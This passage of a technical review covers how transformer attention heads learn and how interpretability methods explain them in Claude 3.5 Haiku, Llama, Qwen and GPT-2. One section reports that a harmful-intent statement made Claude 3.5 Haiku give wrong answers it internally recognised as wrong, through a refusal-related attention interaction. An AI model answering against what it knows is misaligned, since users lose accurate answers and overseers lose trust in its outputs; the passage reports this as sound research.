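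Ordinary joint training followed the same order even though nothing in the setup required it. On the one-symbol task, attention did not change noticeably until about step 31, after the output weights had separated. The formulas for early weights in the previous section predict the same lag for the same reason, although they concern a different task and model.

### Optimisers, depth and real text

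All five main theories analyse a single attention layer and assume plain gradient descent. They differ in what else they leave out.

| Theory | Softmax | Token positions | Training data | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Only in experiments | No | Random vectors | Softmax attention on the same task |
| Kunin and colleagues | No | No | Random vectors | Simulated linear attention |
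| Yüksel and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Artificial sequences | A near-standard one-block transformer |
| Chen and colleagues | Yes | No | Artificial sequences | A one-layer model on real text |
| Han and Ghoshdastidar | Yes | No | Random strings | Small models on six artificial tasks |

None of these tests tracks the predicted stages across a large language model's checkpoints. The best-known sudden change in real models' attention is the formation of heads that copy from earlier text, but its suddenness alone doesn't show which of these mechanisms, if any, causes it.

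The choice of optimiser could remove the stages. Adam, long the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. In an idealised version that moves every weight at the same constant speed, a and b would each reach √s after a time of √s. The plateau would disappear, and the component with s = 1 would finish before the one with s = 4. Real Adam is less uniform, but it can still shorten a plateau caused by small gradients.

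In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) show that all the heads in linear attention learn at once under a simplified form of Muon, an optimiser that takes equal-sized steps in all directions of a weight matrix. A direction with λ = 0.1 takes about 1.6 times as long to learn as one with λ = 0.4, compared with 16 times under gradient descent. Dragutinović and colleagues note that developers have already used Muon to train DeepSeek-V4, so the result matters for current models.

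They also found that the optimiser affects what the heads learn. They trained a transformer with two softmax attention layers to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When they tested it on steps of −2, the model trained by gradient descent did nearly as well as on steps of 2, while the model trained with Muon did poorly. The gradient descent model relied more on one head than the Muon model, which used both more equally. But the stages that Yüksel and colleagues observed persisted when they changed the optimiser, so plain gradient descent isn't always necessary for staged learning.

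Deep transformers raise a different problem because the inputs to a later attention layer come from earlier layers that are also learning. The eigenvectors that determine the order of learning are fixed by the data in linear attention, but in a deep transformer they and their eigenvalues would change during training. A direction that is weak when a head starts learning could become strong before the head has finished, and none of these theories predicts which direction the head would then learn.

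## Explaining individual attention choices in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers who study a finished model can read off its matrices and residual streams instead of predicting them. They can then try to explain one attention choice at a time, such as why a head attended to one answer and not another. Some of the most detailed attempts concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was available to the public until Anthropic retired it in February 2026, according to the company's *Model deprecations*.

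### Expanding a score into feature pairs

The method that Kamath and colleagues introduced in July 2025 to explain attention through features is called query-key attribution. Its sparse autoencoders rewrite the residual stream at each position as:

x = sum over active features of (activation × direction) + bias + error

The activation measures how strongly a feature is present at that token. The bias is a constant vector, and the error is whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. The attention score is then a sum of products, one for each part of the query's stream paired with each part of the key's. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the term for query feature i and key feature j:

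contribution(i, j) = z_i × z_j × (q_i · k_j) / √d

Here z_i and z_j are the activations, q_i is the query that feature i's direction produces, and k_j is the key that feature j's direction produces. The activations change with the prompt, but the rest of the formula depends only on the weights.

Suppose a head at the end of a multiple-choice question attends to the option "1945". Two features are active at the query's position: "needs an answer" (activation 2) and "open bracket" (activation 1). Two are active at the key's position: "correct answer" (activation 3) and "year" (activation 1). The last number in each product below is an invented value for the fixed part of the formula.

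| | "correct answer" (3) | "year" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "needs an answer" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
| "open bracket" (1) | 1 × 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 |

The four terms add up to a score of 3.3. The largest, which pairs "needs an answer" with "correct answer", contributes 3.0. With the bias and the error included, each side has four parts and the score has 16 terms. Seven of these involve an error, so nobody can say what they stand for.

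The attention weight on an option also depends on the scores at other positions, because the softmax normalizes across them. If two wrong options have the "year" feature but not "correct answer", each scores 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, and the right option gets 93% of the weight. If the model marked all three options as correct, each would score 3.3 and get a third of the weight. The table for "1945" would be identical in both cases, so explaining its weight also requires inspecting the tables for the other positions.

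Real models complicate the method. Many normalise the residual stream before it enters an attention head, a step the method treats as linear. Many also rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions, so the score depends partly on the distance between the tokens, which no feature in the stream represents.

### Which heads carried the information

A model has many heads, and most of what they attend to has nothing to do with a given answer. Kamath and colleagues therefore start from an attribution graph, a diagram of the model's computation on one prompt. Its nodes are features, and its edges show how much one feature contributed to another. For an edge between two tokens, they calculate each head's share, which they call its head loading:

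loading = attention weight × a_s × a_t × (v_t · W_O W_V v_s)

The source feature s is at the attended token and the target feature t is at the current token. Their activations are a_s and a_t, and their directions are v_s and v_t. The last factor measures how well the head's output-value circuit turns one direction into the other.

Suppose the activations are 2 and 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and a last factor of 0.5 has a loading of 0.9. A second head has a weight of 0.1 and a last factor of 1, so its loading is 0.2. A third head also has a weight of 0.9, but its last factor is zero, so it carries nothing between these two features and we don't need to explain its attention to understand this edge.

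Loadings are easy to compute only if the two features are one layer apart. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information crossing five layers can pass through any head or stay in the residual stream at each layer, which gives 13^5, or 371,293, routes. The team avoids this by placing sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge spans a single layer. However, this makes edges through the MLPs only approximations around the prompt in question, and they may not hold for other prompts.

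### Choosing the correct answer

In one prompt, the team asked the model what year World War II ended and gave it the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answered "B". Anthropic's earlier method, which froze the attention weights, showed that information about "B" had moved from the option to the answer, but not why the attention heads had selected that option.

Head loadings narrowed the search to a fairly small group of heads. In these heads, "correct answer" features on the key side raised the score in combination with the constant bias on the query side, which gives the heads some tendency to attend to correct answers whatever the current token is. They also raised it in combination with query-side features for needing to answer a multiple-choice question, which strengthen that tendency when it is useful.

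To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed only the input to the heads' keys. They weakened the "correct answer" features on the tokens of option B, and in further runs added them to option A or option C. The model's answer changed as the proposed mechanism predicts. Because the intervention was limited to the keys, this is better evidence about attention than steering a whole residual stream.

However, this explanation depends on the model having already marked "1945" as correct, which also needs explaining. The graph suggests that the model combined a feature for 1945 as the end of the war with features from the question, but error terms hid the inputs from other tokens. The mechanism also can't work when the options come before the question, because the model has to process each option before it has any information about the question, so it can't yet mark one as correct.

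Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) tested the same type of head on 129 questions with two options each. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly. When the researchers put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy dropped to 48.1%, about chance. The "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, so the model had usually identified the right answer even when it failed to give it.

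Attention accounts for much of the difference. The "correct answer" keys still interacted as usual with queries for an answer, but there was a competing interaction. A query feature associated with refusing a request and offering something safer interacted negatively with key features for harmful content. This lowered the scores on the right option, and the heads often attended to the wrong one. In a typical answer-selection head, the strength of this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the mean for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature's interaction with "correct answer" was negligible.

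Weakening the refusal feature restored most of the correct answers, even when the researchers changed only the input to some heads' queries. However, weakening the harm feature on the right option did not restore them consistently, possibly because the model spreads its assessment of harm over several features and layers. Anthropic asks readers to treat these findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting.

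### Comparing a banana with its colour

When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", the model says "Yes", and when "yellow" is replaced with "red", it says "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model does this by recalling that bananas are yellow and then comparing that with the stated colour.

The team traced "Yes" back to a feature for plausible properties of things and "No" back to a feature for discordant statements. Both features got much of their input from the word "banana", and the inputs were too similar to explain the different outcomes. The difference was in which heads carried the inputs, and the team calls the two sets concordance heads and discordance heads.

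The attributions show that both sets of heads compare the colour with "banana" in their attention scores, using queries from the colour word and keys from "banana". In concordance heads, the yellow and banana features together raise the score, and the red and banana features together lower it. In discordance heads, the signs are reversed. A matching colour therefore makes the concordance heads attend to "banana" and write a signal to the residual stream that the property is plausible. A clashing colour makes the discordance heads attend to "banana" and write a signal that the statement is discordant.

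In the yellow version, the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the queries of these heads. The concordance heads then attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more to it, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of a single head of either kind was enough to change an answer. Changing the answer from "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads took a larger change than changing it from "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while one sign of a mismatch is enough to reject it.

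The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. Given "18+5=23?", the concordance heads attend from "23" to "5". Given "18+6=23?", the discordance heads attend to "6" instead. The main query feature represents numbers separated by intervals of five. Here too, the team saw no clear sign that the model first worked out the sum.

The two sets of heads differ in their weights, with the eigenvalues of W_Q^T W_K mostly positive in concordance heads and mostly negative in discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means that a direction scores positively against itself, so the head favours tokens that match the current one, while a negative eigenvalue means a match lowers the score. The neural feature ansatz could not predict this difference because neural feature matrices don't record these signs.

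Some cases involve more than one comparison. For a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small), heads combined "opposite" features in the query with "adjective" features in the key, among other things. When the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features, the model stopped favouring "grand" (big) and began to predict synonyms of "petit", such as "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but smaller effect.

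### The same kinds of head on ordinary text

All these circuits come from prompts that researchers wrote to bring out a particular behaviour, and a head may do something else on other text. *HeadVis* (Luger and colleagues, May 2026), the source of the Zambia example, describes a tool for checking this. The tool shows a head's attention over a large and varied collection of text and computes attributions for any pair of tokens.

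One early-layer head was already known to help the model track line width by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, it also attends between the pieces of a long word, such as from "ability" to "interpret". Its third behaviour is to attend from the second piece of a year to the first, such as from "776" to "1" when the tokenizer splits 1776. The researchers checked that the three behaviours were distinct by plotting the head's queries, keys and outputs along the directions in which they varied most, and each behaviour formed its own cluster.

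Researchers call such a head polysemantic, meaning it has several unrelated functions. Most heads may be like this. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* estimated that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small are polysemantic.

The years behaviour also exposed a weakness in the attributions. In individual examples, they paired a key feature for "1" with a query feature for the specific three digits that followed, which suggested that the head would respond to any year from 1000 to 1999. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in an otherwise fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attributions nor the attention patterns had revealed this limit, which shows that an account can be right about every example examined and still make wrong predictions about new ones.

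The answer-selection head gave a different result. None of the examples with the highest attention were multiple-choice questions, which are rare in ordinary text. The head also attended to relevant material in sentiment-classification tasks and in dialogues between two speakers. In each case, a key feature marked some content as relevant, a query feature indicated that the model was about to produce matching content, and the head copied what it attended to. But the features were different each time. For example, the query feature for multiple choice was never active together with the key feature for sentiment.

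To test whether this is one behaviour or many, the researchers passed the "correct answer" feature through the head's key matrix and looked for other features that ended up nearby. The closest ones also marked various kinds of relevant content, although their directions in the residual stream were almost at right angles to that of the "correct answer" feature. A key matrix can bring such different directions together because it compresses a large stream into a small space. For example, a matrix that adds two coordinates gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same key. By contrast, for the years behaviour of the line-width head, the closest features were all about years.

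Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has a single general function, but they are not fully convinced. They have looked at only a few examples, and their description of the function is too vague to test against every text.

### Attending to the odd one out

A third head, in the middle layers, attends mostly among places, people and teams, but not according to which ones belong together. Given the footballers Messi and Modrić, it attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, rather than to Modrić, who did.

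To test the opposite idea, Luger and colleagues generated 185 sentences, each stating that five cities were all in a certain country when one of them was not. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. Choosing a city at random would pick the foreign one 20% of the time.

They then compared the countries' queries with the cities' keys, after subtracting the average from each. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and 0.01 between a country and cities elsewhere. In the residual stream, countries and their own cities had an average similarity of 0.17, so the head's matrices had reversed the sign of the similarity. The researchers call this same-set suppression.

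Given these numbers, an explanation of the attention has to include the competition between positions. The foreign city's similarity to the country is close to zero, and it gets the attention because the other four cities have low scores. If those four each score −2 and the foreign city scores 0, for example, the softmax gives the foreign city 65% of the weight and each of the others about 9%. Expanding only the foreign city's score into feature pairs might reveal no large terms, because the cause is in the other cities' low scores.

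On ordinary text the pattern is much less clear. Some of the head's strongest examples have nothing to do with places, and others involve several places in one region with no odd one out. The Zambia example only partly fits the pattern. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with Lusaka, Zambia's capital, lowered the attention nearly as much as replacing it with "Zambia" did. With the other 51 African countries, the median attention was 0.27. This is well above the 0.08 for Zambia, as suppression predicts, but far below the original 0.87. Something specific to Ivory Coast must therefore have mattered too. Luger and colleagues regard same-set suppression as one part of what the head does with places.

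### Why heads are hard to split into simple parts

Researchers have had some success replacing an MLP layer with a large set of simple features, each with one recognisable meaning. They would like to do the same for attention layers, but there are several obstacles.

Other heads can take over when researchers disable one. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally" in the earlier example, Kamath and colleagues had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of its heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a head in a later layer starts to. When they froze the attention of the heads they weren't altering, they had to alter fewer than half as many. An experiment on a single head can therefore show no effect even if that head is normally responsible for the behavior.

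A behaviour may also be spread over several heads from the start, which is called attention superposition. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) imitated the layers of an 18-layer model with 100,000 simple features, each able to combine the attention patterns of several heads. When they limited each feature to one head, the imitation needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate. They also found signs that such features extend across layers. This evidence is indirect, and a year later Luger and colleagues knew of no confirmed example in a real large model.

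Even a head with a single function could be hard to describe if its query-key circuit has a high rank, meaning that it makes many independent comparisons between a query and a key. A rank-one circuit is easy to describe because it multiplies one property of the query by one property of the key. A real head can make as many comparisons as its queries have dimensions, and the answer-selection head may need many comparisons for one function. Luger and colleagues doubt that sums of rank-one heads can reproduce every real head, though they think many functions might need only two to six comparisons.

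Jermyn and colleagues had already tried to build attention patterns from rank-one pieces, but they could not match the original patterns faithfully with reasonably few active pieces. In nearly every version, about a thousand features that continued repeated patterns accounted for almost all of the reconstruction, and adding more features of other kinds did not help. They could not rule out a fault in their training method, but they suspected that the rank-one form was too simple.

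A newer approach splits up the weights instead of the activations. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) divided the matrices of a small language model (four layers, 67 million parameters) into rank-one parts. They trained the parts so that only a few mattered for any given input and removing any combination of the others would leave the output nearly unchanged. A single part can span all the heads in a layer.

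One query part and one key part, both active on almost every token, together made several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query part sharply reduced this attention, while removing most other query parts changed average attention very little. Another query part was active on verbs such as "is" and "was", but it usually affected the output only after words such as "there" or "it", as in "there is". Braun and colleagues' explanation is that a query part affects attention only if a matching key part is active earlier in the text. It is unknown whether the approach would work on a model as large as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

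Outside researchers can now look for similar cases in open models. *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) made the tool available for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that include attention, made with a method from a group at Fudan University.

None of this work shows how the heads came to have these matrices. The results on the questions with harmful intent come closest. The base model, an earlier stage of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained only to predict text, answered all 129 correctly despite the added statements, so later training must have changed how the model responds to them. Anthropic does not know whether this training created the interaction between refusal and harm features or extended one the base model already had to new situations.

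## Methods checked on toy attention heads and then used on Llama and Qwen

Researchers can't check the feature pairs found in Claude 3.5 Haiku against a list of the features the model uses, because no such list exists. They can make one for a toy attention head by generating artificial inputs in which chosen features determine where the head should attend. They train the head on these inputs, then apply a measuring method to it without using the list. A method that fails to recover the chosen features is wrong, at least for heads of that kind. If the method recovers them, researchers can try it on a large model without assuming any theory of how that model learned.

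### Comparing matching and non-matching keys

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (ICML 2026), Andrew Lee, Yonatan Belinkov, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg checked their method on a toy attention head before using it on Llama and Qwen. The toy head receives 16 items, each with one of ten labels and two hidden codes, which we can think of as colour and shape. It also receives a selector with the colour and shape of one item but not its label. The head has to attend to that item and report its label. The items and the selector encode colour and shape along different random directions, so the head has to learn query and key matrices that align the two encodings.

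Each code is a list of 2 to 12 numbers, so the researchers know how many dimensions it should occupy. To find the dimensions that the trained head uses for colour, they proceed as follows:

1. Take a query and two keys. One key matches the query's colour and the other doesn't, but both keys have the same shape.
2. Multiply the query by each key's transpose, which gives a matrix with every product of a query coordinate and a key coordinate. Average these matrices over many samples, separately for matching and non-matching keys.
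3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the contrastive covariance.
4. Split the result into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys, using a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Keep the strongest pairs that together make up 99% of the matrix's squared length.

Suppose a head has two dimensions, with colour (+1 or −1) in the first coordinate and shape (+1 or −1) in the second. If the query and key happen to agree in shape three quarters of the time, the averages are:

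matching colour: [1 0; 0 0.5]

different colour: [−1 0; 0 0.5]

difference: [2 0; 0 0]

The shape entries cancel, leaving a matrix of rank 1 that picks out the colour coordinate. Its diagonal sums to 2, which is how much a matching colour raises the average score before division by √d. The matrix [0 2; 0 0] also has rank 1, but its diagonal sums to zero. Queries and keys would then be correlated without affecting attention, so the method needs a separate test of whether the head uses the directions it finds.

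Lee and colleagues tested this by taking the keys of the correct item and another item and exchanging only their coordinates within the recovered dimensions. Exchanging both the colour and the shape coordinates moved all of the attention to the other item, while exchanging random dimensions moved much less. The method also recovered the right number of dimensions whenever both codes fitted into the head. For a code of three numbers, each +1 or −1, the queries and keys lay at the same eight corners of a cube in the recovered dimensions.

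When the codes together had more dimensions than the head, the head packed them into overlapping directions and the method no longer recovered the correct numbers. Even when the codes fit, the head treated a three-number code as three separate features, since the numbers within it varied independently. But the method still returned a single three-dimensional "colour", because the researchers had specified that contrast.

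### Categories and boxes in Llama

In Llama 3.1-8B, the researchers first examined "filter heads", which attend to the items in a list that belong to a requested category. They wrote 2,000 prompts, chose the three most selective heads, and compared the keys of items in the category with those of the other items. For each of five categories (fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries), the contrastive covariance had rank 1, so all five fit into five of a head's 128 dimensions.

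Swapping two items' keys within those five dimensions shifted attention from one category to another, for example from a fruit to an animal. It worked much better than swapping five random dimensions, but some attention stayed where it was, so the heads must also use features that the method missed.

The comparison is also less controlled than in the toy task, where the two keys differed only in colour. Fruits differ from vehicles in many ways besides their category, and the prompts don't hold those differences fixed. The direction for "fruit" might partly represent "edible", for example.

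The second experiment had tighter controls. Each of 3,000 prompts put nine objects in lettered boxes and asked which box held one of them. Nine heads attended to the right box at least 30% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. These heads could find the box by order (the jam came second, so attend to the second box) or by the object's identity (attend to the box that goes with jam). The researchers isolated order by asking about the same object every time and shuffling the order, and isolated identity by pairing each prompt with a copy that asked about a different object.

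| Feature in Llama 3.1-8B | Dimensions found | Effect of swapping keys within them |
|---|---|---|
| Category | 1 for each of five categories | Moved part of the attention |
| Order of the object | 2 or 3 | Moved part of the attention |
| Identity of the object | 9 or 10 | Moved part of the attention |
| Order and identity together | – | Moved most of the attention |

Swapping random dimensions had almost no effect in the box experiment. The order dimensions also worked for objects that the researchers had not used to find them, so they are less likely to encode something about one particular object. Lee and colleagues also found low-rank subspaces in Qwen 3-4B and repeated the category and box swaps there.

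The method can also divide up an attention score by splitting the query into a part for order, a part for identity and a remainder. The three partial scores add up exactly to the original. In one example, the head relied more on identity than on order, and part of the score came from neither. Some wrong boxes also had high partial scores that would be hard to notice in the attention weights. Because someone has to choose the contrast in advance, the method can show how much of the score the chosen features leave unexplained, but not what accounts for the rest.

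### Why singular vectors might be features

Another approach looks for candidate features in the head's own weights. Singular value decomposition can also be applied directly to the query-key matrix, which turns the score into a sum:

score(i, j) = sum over k of [σ_k × (u_k · x_i) × (v_k · x_j)] / √d

Here u_k and v_k are the singular vectors, and σ_k is the strength of the pair. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. Each one pairs a direction at the query's position with a direction at the key's, a pairing that neural feature matrices leave out. Researchers had noticed that these directions often seemed to match features, and *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* used them in 2024 to trace how heads in GPT-2 communicate. But it wasn't clear why the directions should match features, since singular vectors must be at right angles to one another and features don't have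 to be.

*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) investigated this with another toy model. The model stored 20 features in 10 dimensions, and its one head had to attend whenever the query contained one chosen feature and the key contained another. After training, the query-key matrix had a single large singular value, and the corresponding singular vectors pointed along the two chosen features. With 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 chosen pairs, singular vectors matched all 20 pairs. In a smaller run with four pairs, the pair with the highest target score aligned first and the others followed, much like the stages in linear attention.

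For a single chosen pair of features x and y, their theorem gives the singular vectors:

u ∝ Σ_X⁻¹ x

v ∝ Σ_Y⁻¹ y

Σ_X is the sum of the outer products of all the features that can occur in the query's token, and Σ_Y is the same sum for the key's token. If the features are spread evenly over all directions, Σ_X is a multiple of the identity, and u points exactly along x. Otherwise, u and x point in different directions. For example, if the only features are (1, 0), which the head should detect, and (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives u ∝ (1, −0.75). This learned direction is at right angles to the second feature, so the head detects the first without responding to the second, but its cosine similarity with the first feature is only 0.8.

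Unlike the toy experiment, the theorem assumes that the target attention comes from a matrix that already has this form, which is the least-squares approximation to "attend when both features are present". The proof shows that no other matrix minimises the loss.

A second theorem allows the features to be slightly uneven, but real features seem to be far more uneven than that. The theorem requires a value below 0.5 on the paper's scale, where 0 is a perfectly even spread. Sparse-autoencoder features in GPT-2 had values from 10 to 55, depending on the layer. When Franco and colleagues made their toy features this uneven, the average cosine similarity between features and singular vectors stayed above 0.75 over most of that range. But even a random direction would score about 0.6, because each feature is compared with the best match among ten singular vectors.

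They also gave a head more feature pairs than it had dimensions. The pairs with the lowest target scores then shared the weakest singular direction, and the head could mix them up.

### A test for models whose features are unknown

The researchers acknowledge that nobody can conclusively establish this alignment in a real model without already knowing its features. They therefore tested whether a few terms of the sum account for most of a head's preference for a token, as they should if singular vectors match features and only a few relevant features are present. They measured this preference by relative attention, the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. For the scores of 3, 1 and 0 in "The rain stopped", the relative attention on "The" is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

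Their test used sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to", where the model should predict "Anna". In Pythia-160M, they examined heads that earlier work had linked to this task. During training, relative attention became concentrated in a few terms, and one to four typically accounted for it. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. The largest terms often had some of the smallest singular values, so a few dominant directions in the matrix can't explain the result. In GPT-2, a few terms were also enough in most cases.

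However, the count of one to four may be too low, because it is the size of the smallest set of terms that adds up to at least the total, and negative terms can cancel positive ones. If the terms were 5, 4, −4 and −3, the total would be 2 and the count would be 1, although every term affects the score. Sparsity also doesn't prove that each direction is a feature. Franco and colleagues note that uneven features could instead draw some singular vectors towards directions that many features share.

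### The smallest signal behind an attention choice

In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) had already used singular vectors to explain why a head attends from one token to another in a particular case. They looked for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest set of directions that made the head do so. They call what those components write in those directions a signal, and without it the head would not have attended to that token. The method needs no auxiliary network, unlike attribution with sparse-autoencoder features.

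*Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, Franco and Crovella's poster on the work, describes the search in two steps. The first finds the fewest singular directions that add up to the relative attention, and the second finds the fewest earlier components whose contributions in those directions add up to it. They use relative attention instead of the softmax because it is linear, so they can divide it exactly among components. When the relative attention falls to zero, the token's attention weight is at most an equal share.

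A token's attention weight can fall below an equal share well before its relative attention reaches zero. If three tokens have scores of 1, 3 and −6, the first token's relative attention is still 2.5, but its weight is only 0.12, well below one third. A search that continues until relative attention reaches zero can therefore wrongly include components that made no difference to whether the head attended to the token.

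*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced a successor, ACC++, that recalculates the softmax after each removal. Each candidate signal is what one earlier component writes along one singular direction. For a head in the tenth layer of GPT-2 small, 118 earlier components (the embedding, 108 heads and 9 MLPs) and 64 directions give 7,552 candidates on the query side. ACC++ ranks them by their estimated effect on the attention weight and removes them in that order until the weight drops below a threshold. In the experiments on English name sentences, the threshold was 2.5 times an equal share of attention, or 0.125 for a text of 20 tokens. This procedure finds a small set of signals but not necessarily the smallest, and a different set might pass the same test.

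Repeating the search for each head that supplied a signal traces a circuit back through the model. The new circuits for the name-prediction task were much smaller than those from the 2025 method:

| Model | Components, 2025 method | Components, ACC++ | Connections, 2025 method | Connections, ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 205 | 85 | 639 | 154 |
| Pythia-160M | 123 | 76 | 354 | 147 |
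| Gemma-2 2B | 688 | 87 | 7,086 | 215 |

Removing the signals lowers the attention weight by construction, whether or not they matter to the model's answer. Franco and colleagues found that altering the signals barely changed the residual stream but affected task performance more than altering random signals did.

The circuits also showed that one head can use different cues to attend to the correct name. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", the answer is "Kelly", the second name in the pair. Four earlier heads in GPT-2 mark "Kelly" as the second item, and a later head attends to it because of that mark. When the answer is the first name in the pair, the same later head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia, the circuits varied more with the wording of the sentence than with the order of the names.

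A language model describes each of these signals after reading the pieces of text where the signal is strongest. To check the description, a language model judges whether the description fits those pieces better than random ones. By this test, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The share was lowest in the largest model, but the three models also differ in ways other than size.

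ACC++ also can't explain why an MLP wrote a signal. When Gemma completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a head at the last word attended to "Dallas" partly because an MLP had added a feature for geographic associations to that word, and the trace ends at that MLP.

### What the toy results support

The toy results show that these methods can find features stored in the form the researchers planted. The evidence on whether Llama stores its features in that form is mixed. A category took up one dimension, which would fit a single pair of singular vectors, but an object's identity took up nine or ten. Franco and colleagues allow for features that span several singular vectors, though the more vectors a feature needs, the less each one reveals about it. Neither paper reports checking whether the "fruit" direction in a filter head lies along one of that head's singular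 vectors, which would test both methods together.

The swaps in Llama are stronger evidence than the toy results and don't depend on them, because they show directly that changing a few dimensions of the keys redirects attention. But they don't show that Llama represents "fruit" as a separate code, as the toy head was built to do for colour and shape. A swap moves everything that varies along the chosen dimensions, whether or not it relates to fruit.

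The formula for singular vectors comes closest to a theory of learning, because it predicts a trained head's query-key matrix from the features that should attract its attention. In the toy model, the researchers supplied those features as training targets. A language model is trained only to predict the next token, so a theory of its attention would also have to derive which features are worth attending to.

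## Induction heads, from two-layer models to large ones

Theorists have come close to deriving one common attention pattern from next-token prediction alone. When a text repeats itself, the token that followed the current one last time is a good guess for what comes next. An induction head attends to that token and copies it. These heads form in language models of many sizes, so researchers can compare theories from toy models with evidence from large ones.

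### The two-head circuit

In the text "red fox saw red", the next word should be "fox" if the pattern repeats. Two heads in different layers can produce this prediction:

1. A previous-token head attends from each word to the one before it and copies that word's identity into the residual stream. The stream at "fox" then holds a mark that means "follows red", and the stream at "saw" holds "follows fox".
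2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "red" forms a query that matches the mark "follows red". Only "fox" has that mark. If the match scores 5 and the other three positions score 0, "fox" gets 98% of the attention weight.
3. The induction head's output-value circuit copies "fox", which makes "fox" more likely as the next word.

One layer isn't normally enough, because the key at "fox" would contain only "fox" and its position, neither of which shows that the previous word was "red". The circuit can work for any pair of words, even one that never occurred in training. Its query-key matrix links the direction for "is red" to the direction for "follows red".

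Anthropic researchers described this circuit in 2021 after analyzing their two-layer toy transformers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) argued that the circuit might account for most in-context learning in models of any size. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off attention heads in more than 50,000 experiments. In models with more than one layer, most in-context learning appeared in a narrow window, roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens into training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the training loss had a small bump there.

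Induction heads and in-context learning might appear together because of a common cause. To test this, the researchers changed the architecture so that keys could include information about the preceding token, which let the circuit form within a single layer. When such a change moved the bump to a different point in training, the induction heads and in-context learning moved with it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that switching off heads in a finished model can't replace this kind of test, because it shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop.

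Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence, which was weaker for larger models:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

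### Learning from the output backwards

It isn't obvious how gradient descent could build this circuit, because the marks are useless until a later head uses them, and that head has nothing to match until the marks exist. *Birth of a Transformer* offers an explanation that starts from an untrained head, which spreads its attention almost evenly. Its output therefore already contains a faint trace of everything in the text, including the right answer.

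The training data were sequences of 256 characters that imitated the bigram statistics of Shakespeare. In each sequence, each of a few "trigger" characters always had the same successor, which the researchers drew at random for that sequence. The letter "t" might always precede "s" in one sequence and "k" in the next, so the model could learn the successor only from the context. When a trigger appeared again, a two-layer transformer predicted its successor with at least 95% accuracy, compared with about 55% for a one-layer model.

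To analyse the learning, the researchers simplified the model. It had one head per layer and a linear layer in place of the MLPs. They kept the embeddings and most of the value and output matrices at their random starting values, and used a single matrix for each head's queries and keys. The circuit then depended on three trainable matrices, which the paper treats as associative memories:

W = sum over stored pairs of (strength × v u^T)

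Multiplying W by u retrieves u's partner v. Many pairs can share one matrix because random high-dimensional vectors are nearly at right angles to each other. In the 128 dimensions used in the experiments, the cosine similarity between two random vectors typically has a magnitude of about 0.09.

The memories form in reverse order, starting with the output matrix. When a trigger recurs, its successor is certain to be in the context, while other characters are no more common than usual. The output matrix can therefore learn to raise the probability of the characters it receives, even when attention is uniform. Only then can attention learn, as in the one-layer models. The induction head's matrix starts to match triggers with marks, which makes clearer marks useful, so the previous-token head learns last. The paper proves that one gradient step on each matrix, in this order, is enough to form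 the memories in a simplified setting with unlimited data.

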